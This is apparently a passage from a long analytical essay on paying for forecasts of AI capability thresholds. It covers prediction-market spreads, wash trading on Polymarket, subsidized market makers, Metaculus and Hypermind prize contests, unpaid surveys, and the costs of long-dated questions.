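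Actual spreads are usually narrower than that. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) measured spreads in 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. The median spread was about 18% of the price in markets with an average price below 10 cents, compared with 4% in markets near 50 cents. That is about 0.9 cents for a contract priced at 5 cents and 2 cents for one priced at 50, so spreads measured in cents are narrower for the low-priced contracts.

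An 18% spread reduces a researcher's profit, but the main obstacle is the number of contracts for sale. Suppose the market is at 3 cents and the right price is 6. With the spread, the researcher buys at about 3.3 cents and expects to make 2.7 cents on each contract instead of 3. To cover $500 of research, they would need to buy more than 18,000 contracts at that price. The seller of each contract risks almost 97 cents to earn about 3, so few people would offer that many without being paid to.

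Dubach suggests this lopsided risk may explain the wide spreads, but the data can't rule out other explanations. The estimates are also rough. Only 33 of the markets had average prices below 10 cents, and a quarter of those had spreads of at least 40% of the price. The 21 markets priced between 30 and 40 cents had a median spread of 26%, wider than the median for unlikely events. More than half of the sample was about cryptocurrencies.

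After allowing for a market's category, price, trading volume and total duration, Dubach found no relationship between the time left until the market closed and the number of contracts on offer. This is encouraging for threshold questions, because a distant deadline may not by itself leave a market with a thin order book.

### Wash trading on Polymarket

Rewards for standing offers can pay for offers that nobody accepts, and two accounts can earn rewards for trading volume by trading with each other.

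Sirolly, Ma and colleagues looked for such accounts in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (first released in November 2025, revised in January 2026), using every trade on Polymarket's order book from November 2022 to October 2025. The trades are public because Polymarket settles them on a blockchain, but traders are identified only by their wallets, and one person can open thousands of wallets.

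Buying and quickly selling again doesn't prove that someone is wash trading, since ordinary day traders do that too. The difference is that wash traders deal mainly with each other. The researchers' method uses this in four steps:

1. They give each wallet a starting score, equal to the share of its trading in markets where it closed out its position at least once.
2. They average each wallet's starting score with the scores of its trading partners, and repeat this until the scores settle.
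3. In each market, they look for a cutoff that separates a group of high-scoring wallets that trade mostly among themselves.
4. They flag a trade if both wallets are above the cutoff.

A day trader who always closes out positions starts with a score of 1. If all the trader's partners hold their contracts until the question resolves, the partners score near zero and the day trader's score falls to about 0.5. Wallets that close out every position and trade only with each other stay at 1.

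In one market about the 2024 US election, wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 passed 7,291 contracts back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. Every trade was at 98.3 cents, so the trades added more than 600,000 contracts to the volume without improving the forecast.

Overall, the method flagged 24% of the contracts that changed hands. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. It also varied widely by subject:

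| Category | Share flagged over the whole period | Share flagged in the highest week |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% |
| Elections | 17% | 95% |
| Politics | 12% | 60% |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% |

These figures count contracts, not dollars. The cheapest way to inflate the count is to trade contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. In one group, about 43,000 wallets traded 188 million contracts worth only about $1 million. The count is therefore especially easy to inflate on questions about unlikely events.

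Nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check the method against, so the figures are estimates. Records of money moving between wallets provide a partial check. Sirolly and colleagues found 1,028 wallets linked by direct transfers that had traded 792 million contracts, almost entirely among themselves, and lost a combined $511. The method flagged 99.9% of the trades within that network. But it missed some suspicious trading, including a group of about 1,800 wallets organized around one trader, and it flagged nothing in Polymarket's three largest markets because it found no clean cutoff.

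The study gives three reasons why wash trading was attractive. Polymarket didn't check traders' identities, it charged no trading fees, and many users expected it to issue its own cryptocurrency token. Crypto companies often give new tokens to their most active users, so traders may have inflated their volume to get a larger share. Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*, quotes Sirolly as saying that peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow rumors about a token, while peaks in genuine trading followed news about the events being traded.

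None of this shows that rewards for standing offers cause wash trading. Traders earn those rewards only while their offers stay in the order book, so trading with themselves gains them nothing. The study didn't test whether markets with liquidity rewards had more wash trading than others.

A funder needs to check which kind of reward it is paying for. In September 2025, Kalshi started a program that rewards volume, and according to its *Liquidity and Volume Incentive Programs*, each market page shows whether the pool rewards liquidity or volume. Kalshi has some protection against abuse because it verifies identities and, as Sirolly and colleagues note, its volume program excluded trades priced below 3 cents or above 97 cents.

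Dubach found that wash trading made up about 1% of trading in the median Polymarket market in March 2026, and 22% in the worst. These figures look lower than earlier ones but aren't comparable, because they include only trades between a wallet and itself, or between two wallets that reversed their trade within a few minutes. This method would have counted trades between the two MAY wallets, but not trades along a long chain of accounts passing on the same contracts.

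### A change in fees

The best evidence on liquidity rewards would come from comparing similar markets before and after an exchange introduced the rewards. The closest study, Qin and Yang's *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), is about fees. It analyzes 1.2 billion trade records, covering a period when Polymarket began charging people who accept standing offers. The fees began in crypto markets in January 2026, in some sports markets in February and in most other markets in March, so Qin and Yang could compare markets that had fees with markets that didn't yet.

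After the fees began, the effective spread, which measures what traders lose by accepting someone else's offer, rose by about 0.8 cents. The median had been about 0.7 cents in 2025. The share of wash trading fell by only 0.04 percentage points, but by this study's measure there was little wash trading before the fees. Qin and Yang warn that their margins of error are implausibly small, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

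The result suggests that traders respond to small changes in cost. Rewards may not have the opposite effect, because a fee discourages people from accepting offers, while a reward encourages people to post them. Qin and Yang also did not estimate how the fees affected forecast accuracy.

In February 2026 Polymarket also introduced rebates for traders whose standing offers others accept. Around the same time, a few wallets began to post a larger share of the offers, which Qin and Yang think is consistent with professional firms moving in. Over the exchange's history, the top 1% of wallets that posted offers accounted for 84% of the volume traded on such offers. A funder who offers rewards may therefore depend on a handful of firms, which could leave as soon as another market paid better.

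### Volume and accuracy

Even if rewards increased trading, the forecasts might not improve. In the Asterisk essay, Dan Schwarz found a statistically significant link between volume and accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Schwarz started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, removed subjects such as sports and crypto, and used AI tools to pick out 6,797 that might be useful to someone other than the bettors. Schwarz then compared the results of the 5,703 that had resolved with their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before they settled.

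Schwarz suggests that shorter markets lack this link because the busiest ones may cover entertaining subjects that attract poorly informed traders, and because experts need time to arrive.

Wash trading may also have added noise to the results. Schwarz attributes part of a jump in volume in November 2024 to "$327 million bet on Romania's election scandal". Sirolly and colleagues found that traders exchanged 326.5 million contracts in a single Polymarket market, on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election. Those contracts were worth only $2.6 million, and the researchers' method flagged 98.5% of the volume as wash trading. The number of contracts is so close to Schwarz's dollar figure that the essay probably counted contracts as dollars, as Polymarket itself does. Errors like this usually make a real link harder to detect, so they could help explain why none appeared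 in the shorter markets.

Even corrected volume figures wouldn't show what a subsidy would do, because heavily covered subjects attract both money and good forecasts. Paying people to trade on whether AI will reach a threshold wouldn't create that coverage.

The trend over time is no clearer. According to Schwarz, total volume in the useful markets stopped growing in late 2024, while accuracy kept improving until early 2025 and then stalled.

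In election markets, the effect of volume on accuracy can easily be confused with the effects of other differences. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi's markets on individual House of Representatives districts were less accurate than its other markets in 2024, and attributes this to low volume weakening traders' incentives. But those markets were also open for only six days, which may also have made them less accurate.

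Comparisons between exchanges depend heavily on how researchers measure accuracy. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis of the 2024 elections in which PredictIt, a smaller exchange with strict limits on bets, pointed to the right outcome most often. Kalshi was right in 78% of markets, and Polymarket, which had by far the most trading, was right in 67%. This measure ignores how confident the forecasts were. Using Brier scores, which account for confidence, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found Polymarket more accurate than Kalshi in every state it compared.

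Paul Tetlock's *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008) suggests that making a market easier to trade in doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Tetlock examined short-term sports and financial contracts on the TradeSports exchange and found that liquidity did not reduce mispricing and sometimes increased it, possibly because the people posting offers underestimated what other traders knew.

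Qin and Yang found something similar in 1,019 resolved Polymarket markets, where wider spreads went with better Brier scores. Their explanation is that specialized markets have wide spreads and attract knowledgeable traders, while popular markets have narrow spreads and attract everyone else. They don't think high trading costs themselves improve forecasts. They didn't identify the specialists directly, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a reward that narrowed the spread on a threshold question could attract more people who had read either the technical reports or only the headlines.

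## Attempts to pay for forecasts about AI

Funders have paid for AI forecasts through prizes and a loss-making market maker, and one trader has proposed liquidity rewards. The sums were mostly small, and only the prize contests led anyone to check the forecasts' accuracy.

### A market maker on Polymarket

In 2023 Ezra Brodey, who had run the markets at an exchange called Insight Prediction, proposed subsidizing real-money markets on AI, nuclear weapons and war. Brodey raised $8,000 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The money would fund an automated market maker on Polymarket, providing "dumb money" for better-informed traders to win. Americans couldn't legally trade on Polymarket, so Brodey recruited Nuño Sempere, who lived in Spain, to run the program.

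Six markets received a subsidy:

| Market | Committed | Reported gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine cut the land bridge to Crimea before November? | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| Is the LK-99 room-temperature superconductor real? | $1,210 | −$938 |
| When will North Korea next test a nuclear weapon? | $805 | −$454 |
| Will there be a military intervention in Niger? | $455 | −$28 |
| Will Russia and Ukraine declare a ceasefire this year? | $305 | −$41 |
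| Does GPT-4 have at least 500 billion parameters? | $305 | +$11 |
| Total | $6,040 | −$4,391 |

Brodey compiled these figures while some markets were still open, and the method of counting losses varies from row to row. The remaining cash and contracts were worth about $1,590, which implies a similar total loss of about $4,450.

Only the GPT-4 market was about AI, and it got 5% of the money. It concerned the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which OpenAI had not disclosed. Polymarket had already listed the question, but few people were offering to trade on it. The market maker made $11 on paper, so traders as a group received no subsidy from it. A security team would have learned little about what GPT-4 could do from even a perfect forecast of its size.

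Brodey attributed $76,292 of trades to the project and calculated that each dollar of liquidity had produced $17.37 of trading. That figure counts only the $4,391 loss as liquidity, and using the $6,040 committed gives $12.63 instead.

Neither figure measures accuracy. The higher one, volume per dollar lost, is also misleading because it would look excellent for a market maker that lost very little by attracting only uninformed traders. Two wash traders who added $2,000 to the volume with every pass could match the project's entire volume in 39 passes and lose nothing.

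Brodey didn't measure whether the subsidy improved the forecasts, and six markets would have been far too few to tell. Brodey also thought Polymarket would very likely have listed the superconductor and North Korea questions anyway.

The project's judges had the same doubt. Its money came from an experimental grant round in which investors funded projects, hoping judges would later buy the successful ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, it was the best-funded project in the round, but the judges struggled to see what it added to the many real-money markets Polymarket already ran. Manifund lists $600 beside the project, apparently the judges' final valuation. Brodey rated it 8 out of 10.

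### The exchange chooses the questions

Brodey particularly wanted a market on AI regulation, similar to a bet Brodey had made with the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, but the market never ran. Polymarket had asked at the start for questions that would resolve by the end of the year, because it might change its platform after that. Later it prioritized very short questions that might go viral, and it turned down some questions it had initially accepted. Markets on Libyan elections and an Iranian nuclear deal had contracts on the blockchain, but Polymarket never published them.

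Brodey blamed this partly on the size of the subsidy, and expected that more money would have persuaded Polymarket to list more technical questions. If so, part of a subsidy has to pay for the exchange's cooperation before any of it can pay for information. The running question has more than a year to go and is unlikely to go viral, so Polymarket would have had two reasons to refuse it in 2023.

Before the project began, a critic on Manifund's site suggested that the first trader would collect a huge fraction of the subsidy. Brodey replied that the biggest winners would be people who exploited large swings later, and conceded this was "not optimal". The land bridge market accounted for two-thirds of the losses. After running the markets, Brodey concluded that an automated market maker suits a fast-moving news story but is a poor way to pay for research on a distant event.

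As a replacement, Brodey suggested a full-time trader who would offer to trade large amounts at regular intervals and stay out of the market in between. For example, a trader who made offers on the first Monday of each month would give a researcher a predictable chance to profit from a month's work, while someone who read an announcement on a Thursday would find nothing to buy. But the published price would be less reliable between those Mondays, and a specialist with urgent evidence would have to wait.

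The project also took more labor than its budget shows. Brodey spent about 40 unpaid hours on it, and Sempere received $800 for programming. Brodey asked for $90,000 in a follow-up request on Manifund, *Subsidize real money prediction markets on high impact topics*. Of that, $57,000 would have gone into the markets and $33,000 to Brodey and Sempere for work such as writing questions, studying the results and improving the software.

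### Ten AI markets for $55,000

In 2025 an active Polymarket trader published *Proposal: Liquid Prediction Markets for AI Forecasting*, asking funders to pay for liquidity rewards. Polymarket then had about 25 AI markets. The trader found most of them uninteresting and all of them thinly traded. One was on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Polymarket was paying $5 a day in rewards for offers on it. The trader wanted to raise $55,000, enough to pay $30 a day on each of ten markets for six months.

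The trader had "no doubt" that the rewards would increase trading, but treated whether they would improve accuracy as a separate question. The trader argued that they could, because the most profitable traders ignore markets where they can't place large bets. If a price looks wrong in a market with plenty of offers, it is worth their time to investigate. This explanation is plausible, but the trader offered no data to support it.

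The trader also argued that posting offers on AI questions would be fairly safe, since the chance of something happening within a year rarely changes much from day to day. The Olympiad question doesn't fit that pattern well, because its answer depended on one contest in July, and AI models reached the gold standard. A single announcement can settle a threshold question just as suddenly. The quoter in the earlier example stood to lose $525 to one well-informed researcher. At $30 a day, someone who collected the whole reward would need two and a half weeks to recover that amount.

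The trader disclosed that they would profit personally from higher rewards, and offered to stay out of the subsidized markets or help pay for them. Two people replied. One asked whether better predictions would make the future go better, and the other promised to mention the proposal in a newsletter. Neither offered money, and there is no sign in the thread that anyone funded the proposal.

The plan comes to $5,475 per market. With the same amount, a funder could subsidize Hanson's market maker, opening at 20%, and set its liquidity parameter, *b*, at about $3,400. A trader who correctly moved the forecast to 35% would expect to make $207. That wouldn't cover $500 of research, but liquidity rewards would pay nothing for moving the forecast.

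The market maker would also probably cost less. If 20% were a fair starting forecast, the funder would expect to lose about $1,700 per market by the time the answer was certain, and could spend the rest on another question. The liquidity rewards would use up the full $5,475 as long as somebody kept posting offers.

Ten markets may be too many for this budget. With *b* at $3,400, the research in the earlier example, which pointed to either 35% or 12.5%, would earn a trader about $114 on average, less than its $500 cost. Splitting the $55,000 between two markets instead would raise *b* to about $17,000 and the expected reward to about $570, which would give a trader a reason to do the research.

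Experience at Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, also favors concentrating the subsidy. A member of its team wrote that subsidies hadn't increased activity unless they made a market one of the best trading opportunities available, and that paying to show a market to more people had worked much better. The team member gave no figures, and people may respond differently when trading for cash. But traders have to notice a subsidy before it can influence them, and an expected profit of $207 has to compete with everything else on the site.

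If nobody notices the market, Hanson's market maker at least makes no trades, and the funder gets its money back.

### Betting on a leaderboard

Some AI markets attract plenty of money without a charitable subsidy. In an Asterisk essay, Schwarz counts about $25 million of trading on several dozen Kalshi and Polymarket questions about which companies will have the top models on particular dates. Schwarz considers these markets too low-quality to help anyone choose an AI supplier or write a regulation.

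Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets illustrate the complaint. They forecast only a week ahead, which is too short to inform most decisions, and Kalshi settles them using Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A company could raise its model's rank by making the model more pleasant to talk to, without changing its ability to attack a hardened computer network.

Schwarz's company sells AI forecasts, so it competes with these markets. But the trader behind the $55,000 proposal, who wanted more money in prediction markets, had already complained that Polymarket's AI questions were mostly about things like the same leaderboard. Subsidizing these markets might make their prices more accurate, but they would still be forecasting the results of a popularity vote.

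Schwarz thinks better markets could still emerge, because people clearly want to trade on AI. But Kalshi and Polymarket choose questions to suit their bettors, so a funder interested in thresholds would probably have to write its own questions and persuade an exchange to list them.

### Metaculus's $50,000 tournament

A tournament organizer can choose the questions without an exchange's approval. Metaculus ran a contest on AI from December 2020 to May 2023. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* lists $50,000 in prizes: $23,500 across three rounds of about 30 questions each, awarded to the top five entrants in each round; $20,000 for the top five overall; and $6,500 for essays.

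Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, commissioned the forecasts. It says it also paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament. Hypermind's forecasters answered the same questions separately.

Metaculus ended up with 111 questions, so the $43,500 for forecasting came to about $390 per question, shared among all the winners. In the running example, a single trader spends $500 on research. Prizes of that size could reward people already good at forecasting AI, but could hardly pay for new investigations.

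The prizes gave entrants even less reason to work on the long-term questions. Each round included questions that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the winners. Entrants had to answer them to qualify for a prize, but the answers didn't affect their scores. Metaculus told entrants that these might be the most important questions in the tournament. Yet someone could meet the requirement by entering any number, which would add to the count of forecasts without adding information.

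The essay award, called the Dreyfus Prize, was the only money tied to the long-term future. It went to the five best analyses, which could explain a forecast or discuss the implications of other people's forecasts. Metaculus therefore paid for arguments, not probabilities, on the questions most like whether AI will reach a distant capability threshold. It could award the prize without waiting for those questions to resolve, but the judges had to assess the arguments without knowing which would turn out to be right.

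Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy checked the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto found that the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions that asked for a number. Higher scores are better, and zero is the score for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. About 30% of the forecasts scored zero or lower.

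Prieto noted that this happened "despite the prize money". The questions may have been unusually hard, or forecasters may have worked on them less carefully. Metaculus didn't run a matching set of questions without prizes, so we can't tell from the scores what effect the money had.

Prieto also found no correlation between accuracy and the number of forecasters or forecasts on a question. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and larger crowds may stop helping somewhere below 25, so a question with three forecasters might not do as well. But the finding suggests that a funder would have gained little by paying for more forecasters on these questions.

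An earlier Metaculus series on AI scored much better, averaging 1.77 on questions that asked for a number. Prieto mentions no prizes for it. Its forecasters were a mix of Metaculus's best performers and AI safety experts, which might explain the difference. But only 11 of these questions had resolved, and they weren't the same as the tournament's. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for spending money on choosing forecasters, and weaker evidence against prizes.

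The forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and research publications, a pattern the overall score doesn't show. Prieto doubts that some of the questions were very informative about AI. For example, several concerned a ranking of supercomputers that people mostly use for numerical simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics processors, the chips commonly used for AI.

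Metaculus's later AI Pathways Tournament had a smaller prize pool and a longer wait for payment. In October 2025, Metaculus listed a pool of $5,000 for 20 questions, or $250 per question, with a closing date of 1 January 2031. Metaculus estimated that its prize formula typically gives the top forecaster 21% of the pool, which would be about $1,050 in this tournament.

On the same page, Metaculus listed 19 questions about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast. These questions had no prize. Once enough questions in both sets have resolved, someone could compare the accuracy of the forecasts, but with about 20 questions in each set, only a very large difference would be convincing.

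### Paying professionals to forecast test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, which typically pays its forecasters by a proper scoring rule. The contest offered $5,000 for each of six questions, divided over four yearly deadlines. The total for all six questions rose from $3,000 for the 2022 deadline to $12,000 for the 2025 deadline. Four of the questions were about the best score that any AI system would have achieved on a particular benchmark by each deadline.

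Open Philanthropy paid for the contest. Its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a $147,180 contract with the company in March 2021, which was probably for this work. If so, only about a fifth of the money went to prizes.

The forecasters badly underestimated first-year progress on two of the four benchmarks. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that they expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by the end of June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Their forecasts were better for a video-recognition test, where progress was somewhat faster than expected, and for a test of resistance to manipulated images, where it was somewhat slower.

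The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline. A research team published the 50.3% score on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. The forecasters were unlucky with the date, but they had still given almost no chance to a score that a model achieved.

Some of the error came from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Even a scoring rule that makes honesty the best strategy can't reward forecasters for uncertainty beyond such a limit. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 40% chance that a higher limit would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's 90% range, but thought the MATH result would very likely still have been a surprise.

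Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. The group had a good track record and an interest in AI, earned a high hourly rate, and could submit any probability distribution. It gave about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than 50.3%, which models went on to reach in 2022. These skilled forecasters also failed to foresee the breakthrough, so the higher pay and less restrictive form didn't help much.

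The contest also discouraged cooperation. Lifland saw little discussion on the question pages and blamed the fixed prize pool, but still posted his own reasoning.

Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH in the second year but missed again on MMLU. At one point their median forecast for the June 2023 MMLU score was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly called this too low, because combining two existing systems would already have scored 74.2%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Hypermind last, behind Metaculus, Steinhardt's own forecasts, and two groups from another tournament, one of AI experts and one of proven general forecasters.

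Metaculus's users did better than Hypermind's forecasters, even though they had no share in Hypermind's prizes and forecast about a month earlier. But the ranking is based on only two benchmarks. Steinhardt also judged the two outside groups' forecasts for 2024 by comparing them with later forecasts from Metaculus, which made it almost impossible for either group to beat Metaculus.

One participant already knew the answer to the MMLU question, having learned GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it, and chose not to forecast. In the discussion under Steinhardt's post, another reader argued that a prediction market should welcome inside information, and the participant replied that people who receive secrets have a duty to keep them. A larger prize would have given people more reason to break that duty, and might have bought a more accurate forecast if someone had done so.

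### Surveys without prizes

From November 2024 to January 2025, the website AI Digest worked with the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop, to survey people's forecasts of AI progress during 2025. They offered a leaderboard but no prize money, and 421 people responded. Between 317 and 380 of them answered each numerical question, several times as many as in the Metaculus tournament. But survey respondents answer in one sitting and aren't asked to keep their forecasts up to date, as tournament participants are.

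Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was 7 points too high on a coding benchmark and about 13 points too low on a test of everyday computer use. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

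The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. These errors offset each other in the combined median.

The organizers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models, which makes these some of the few threshold questions with known results:

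| Risk area | Would the rating rise? | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | From low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | From medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | From low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | From medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

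That verdict depends on the weapons question. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, and Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, expected to have to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later reported it as a yes. Without that question, the average Brier score is 0.14, much better than guessing. Three questions are too few to establish how good the forecasters were, particularly when one disputed answer changes the result this much.

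OpenAI had raised the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings by April 2025. A respondent who changed their mind in February couldn't update their forecast, because the survey had closed. An unpaid survey of this kind can show what people expected at the start of a year, but its warnings can't improve as evidence arrives.

Careful question-writing might have improved the survey more than prizes. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the result was $30.4 billion. The organizers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used old data for OpenAI. A few hours of checking could have corrected this error, which affected hundreds of forecasts. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was roughly triple the starting figure, and tripling the corrected one would have given $19.2 billion,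 which is closer to the result but still too low.

The survey also took little time to run. Lifland, who helped run it in both years, logged 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that others had spent between 20 and 60 hours in total. It was meant to record how fast AI was moving compared with people's expectations and to identify good forecasters. Lifland did not expect the forecasts to guide important decisions directly. Identifying good forecasters is difficult with so few questions, and Lifland worried that people were reading too much into the top places on the leaderboard.

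Few respondents explained their answers. Epoch AI found 33 written reasons for the revenue forecasts among 317 respondents. Removing the competition for money evidently wasn't enough to make most people share their thinking.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, published a detailed review on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but expected only $17 billion in revenue. The review also gives forecasts for the end of 2026, including a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research and a 0.5% chance of humans permanently losing control of some AI systems. Those events are much closer to the risks that safety frameworks address than next week's leaderboard is. Cotra published these probabilities without a subsidy, but they are one person's estimates and were fixed at the start of the year.

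The AI Futures Project and AI Digest collected a new round of forecasts until 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* again made every question optional, so people could answer only those they knew something about. Under Metaculus's 2020 rules, a computer security expert who did that would have been ineligible for a prize.

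## What is different about threshold questions

The AI contests mostly paid for forecasts of numbers, such as test scores, that would be published within a few years. A threshold question can take longer to pay out, and its answer often depends on a developer's judgment of its own models. The developer's staff may know the answer well before the public does, and some of them can influence it.

### Waiting for the money

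Suppose the running question had two years to go instead of 13 months. The market is at 20%, and a trader thinks the right figure is 22%. At *b* = $1,000, correcting the price puts about $25 at risk for an expected profit of $1.22, or 4.8%. Government bonds paying 4% a year would earn about 8% on the same money with no risk, so the trader doesn't make the trade.

At 20 cents, a yes contract beats the bonds only for someone who puts the chance above 21.6%. A no contract costs 80 cents, which ties up more money for a smaller gain, so it beats the bonds only for someone who puts the chance below 13.5%. Anyone whose estimate is between those figures has no reason to trade.

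Unlikely events are harder still. If a two-year market is at 5%, a no contract costs 95 cents and pays at most $1, a gain of 5.3%. Even a trader certain the event won't happen would earn more from bonds. The same is true at any yes price below about 7.5 cents, so the market could show 7% for an event that every trader considers impossible. Yes contracts can also pay out early, while no contracts have to wait for the deadline, which pushes the yes price up a little more.

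Delay hurts scoring-rule subsidies most, because the people they pay have to put up money and wait for the question to resolve. Liquidity rewards pay a quoter every day, but the researcher who trades against the quoter still has to wait. Tournament entrants stake no money but also wait for their prizes. Metaculus solved that problem by leaving the questions that were slowest to resolve out of its scores, which also removed the reward for answering them carefully.

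One remedy is to pay interest on traders' positions. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) reports that Polymarket began paying 4% a year on some long-dated political markets in mid-2025. Polymarket checks the value of each position every hour and pays the interest daily from its own funds.

Shabashev gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that JD Vance will win the 2028 election. Four years of interest comes to about 16%, so Shabashev argues that without the payments, the contract would have to trade below 64 cents. That overstates the effect, because the buyer gives up interest on the price of the contract, not on the full dollar it might pay. The break-even price is about 69 cents, still 11 points below the trader's estimate.

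Forgone interest is a small cost in a small market. A trader who moves the running question from 20% to 35% at *b* = $8,200 ties up about $1,700 and forgoes $74 in interest over 13 months at 4%. An operator that kept the stakes in government bonds could pass the interest on to traders at no cost to the funder.

A funder who pays the interest directly has to be careful not to set the rate too high. Anyone can buy a yes and a no contract together for $1, collect interest without having an opinion, and get the dollar back when the question resolves. If the rate is higher than bonds pay, people will do this for profit, and the funder will be paying for trades that add no information.

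### Shorter questions and other people's forecasts

The funder could also split the running question into quarters. If we treat the time left as one year, a 20% chance of an announcement is equivalent to a 5.4% chance in each quarter that begins without one, and 22% to 6.0%. At *b* = $1,000, a trader who corrects a one-quarter question from 5.4% to 6.0% risks $6.33 and expects to make 34 cents, a return of 5.3% in three months, compared with about 1% from bonds. The trader can then use the money for the next quarter's question.

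However, the funder's maximum loss rises from about $1,600 to about $3,100, because each question opens at a lower probability, which makes it more expensive to subsidize. Also, if only the current quarter is open for trading, a security team never gets more than three months' notice. Opening all four quarters at once would give more notice, but the money in the later ones would be tied up for as long as before.

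Reciprocal scoring removes the wait by paying people to predict another group's forecast. The organizer splits forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays the members of each according to how close they come to the other group's median. If the second group's median is 30%, someone in the first group who said 35% has a squared error of 0.0025, and someone who said 20% has a squared error of 0.01. The organizer can pay them that week. The idea is that skilled people who can't coordinate can best match each other by estimating the truth.

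Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. On questions whose answers they could check, they found that people paid this way forecast about as well as people paid on outcomes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for events years away, where good forecasters may all overlook the same things. Hypermind's forecasters and the Samotsvety group both failed to foresee the jump in MATH scores, and reciprocal scoring could have paid each group for agreeing with the other. Paying for agreement didn't improve accuracy in the Mechanical Turk and SciCast experiments.

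Hossain and colleagues describe a version for traders who arrive one at a time, called a self-resolving market. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending, and the final forecast then stands in for the outcome. Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 20% to 35%, and the final forecaster says 33%. If the market pays for improvements as Hanson's does, with *b* = $1,000, the trader gets $46 immediately. If the final forecast is instead 20%, the trader loses $54. The designers proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

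Like WOMAC, both methods can penalize a specialist who knows something the other forecasters don't. A funder could reduce this problem by collecting the evidence first and giving it to all the forecasters.

### Three questions about one announcement

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI speeding up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy gives two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, compared with progress without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. The doubling doesn't have to have happened yet, because the policy applies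 if Anthropic will "observe or expect" it.

On 2 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, said that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic said in another amendment to the prospectus that the company had met it. Anthropic based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

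Suppose a funder had opened three questions in October, all closing on 12 November:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic state that it has met the threshold? | Yes | The amended prospectus says so |
| Will Anthropic state that one of its models has met the threshold? | No | The company's decision rests on expected models, and it said that Mythos 5.2 fell short |
| Will AI have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic? | Disputed | Estimates are close to two, but uncertain |

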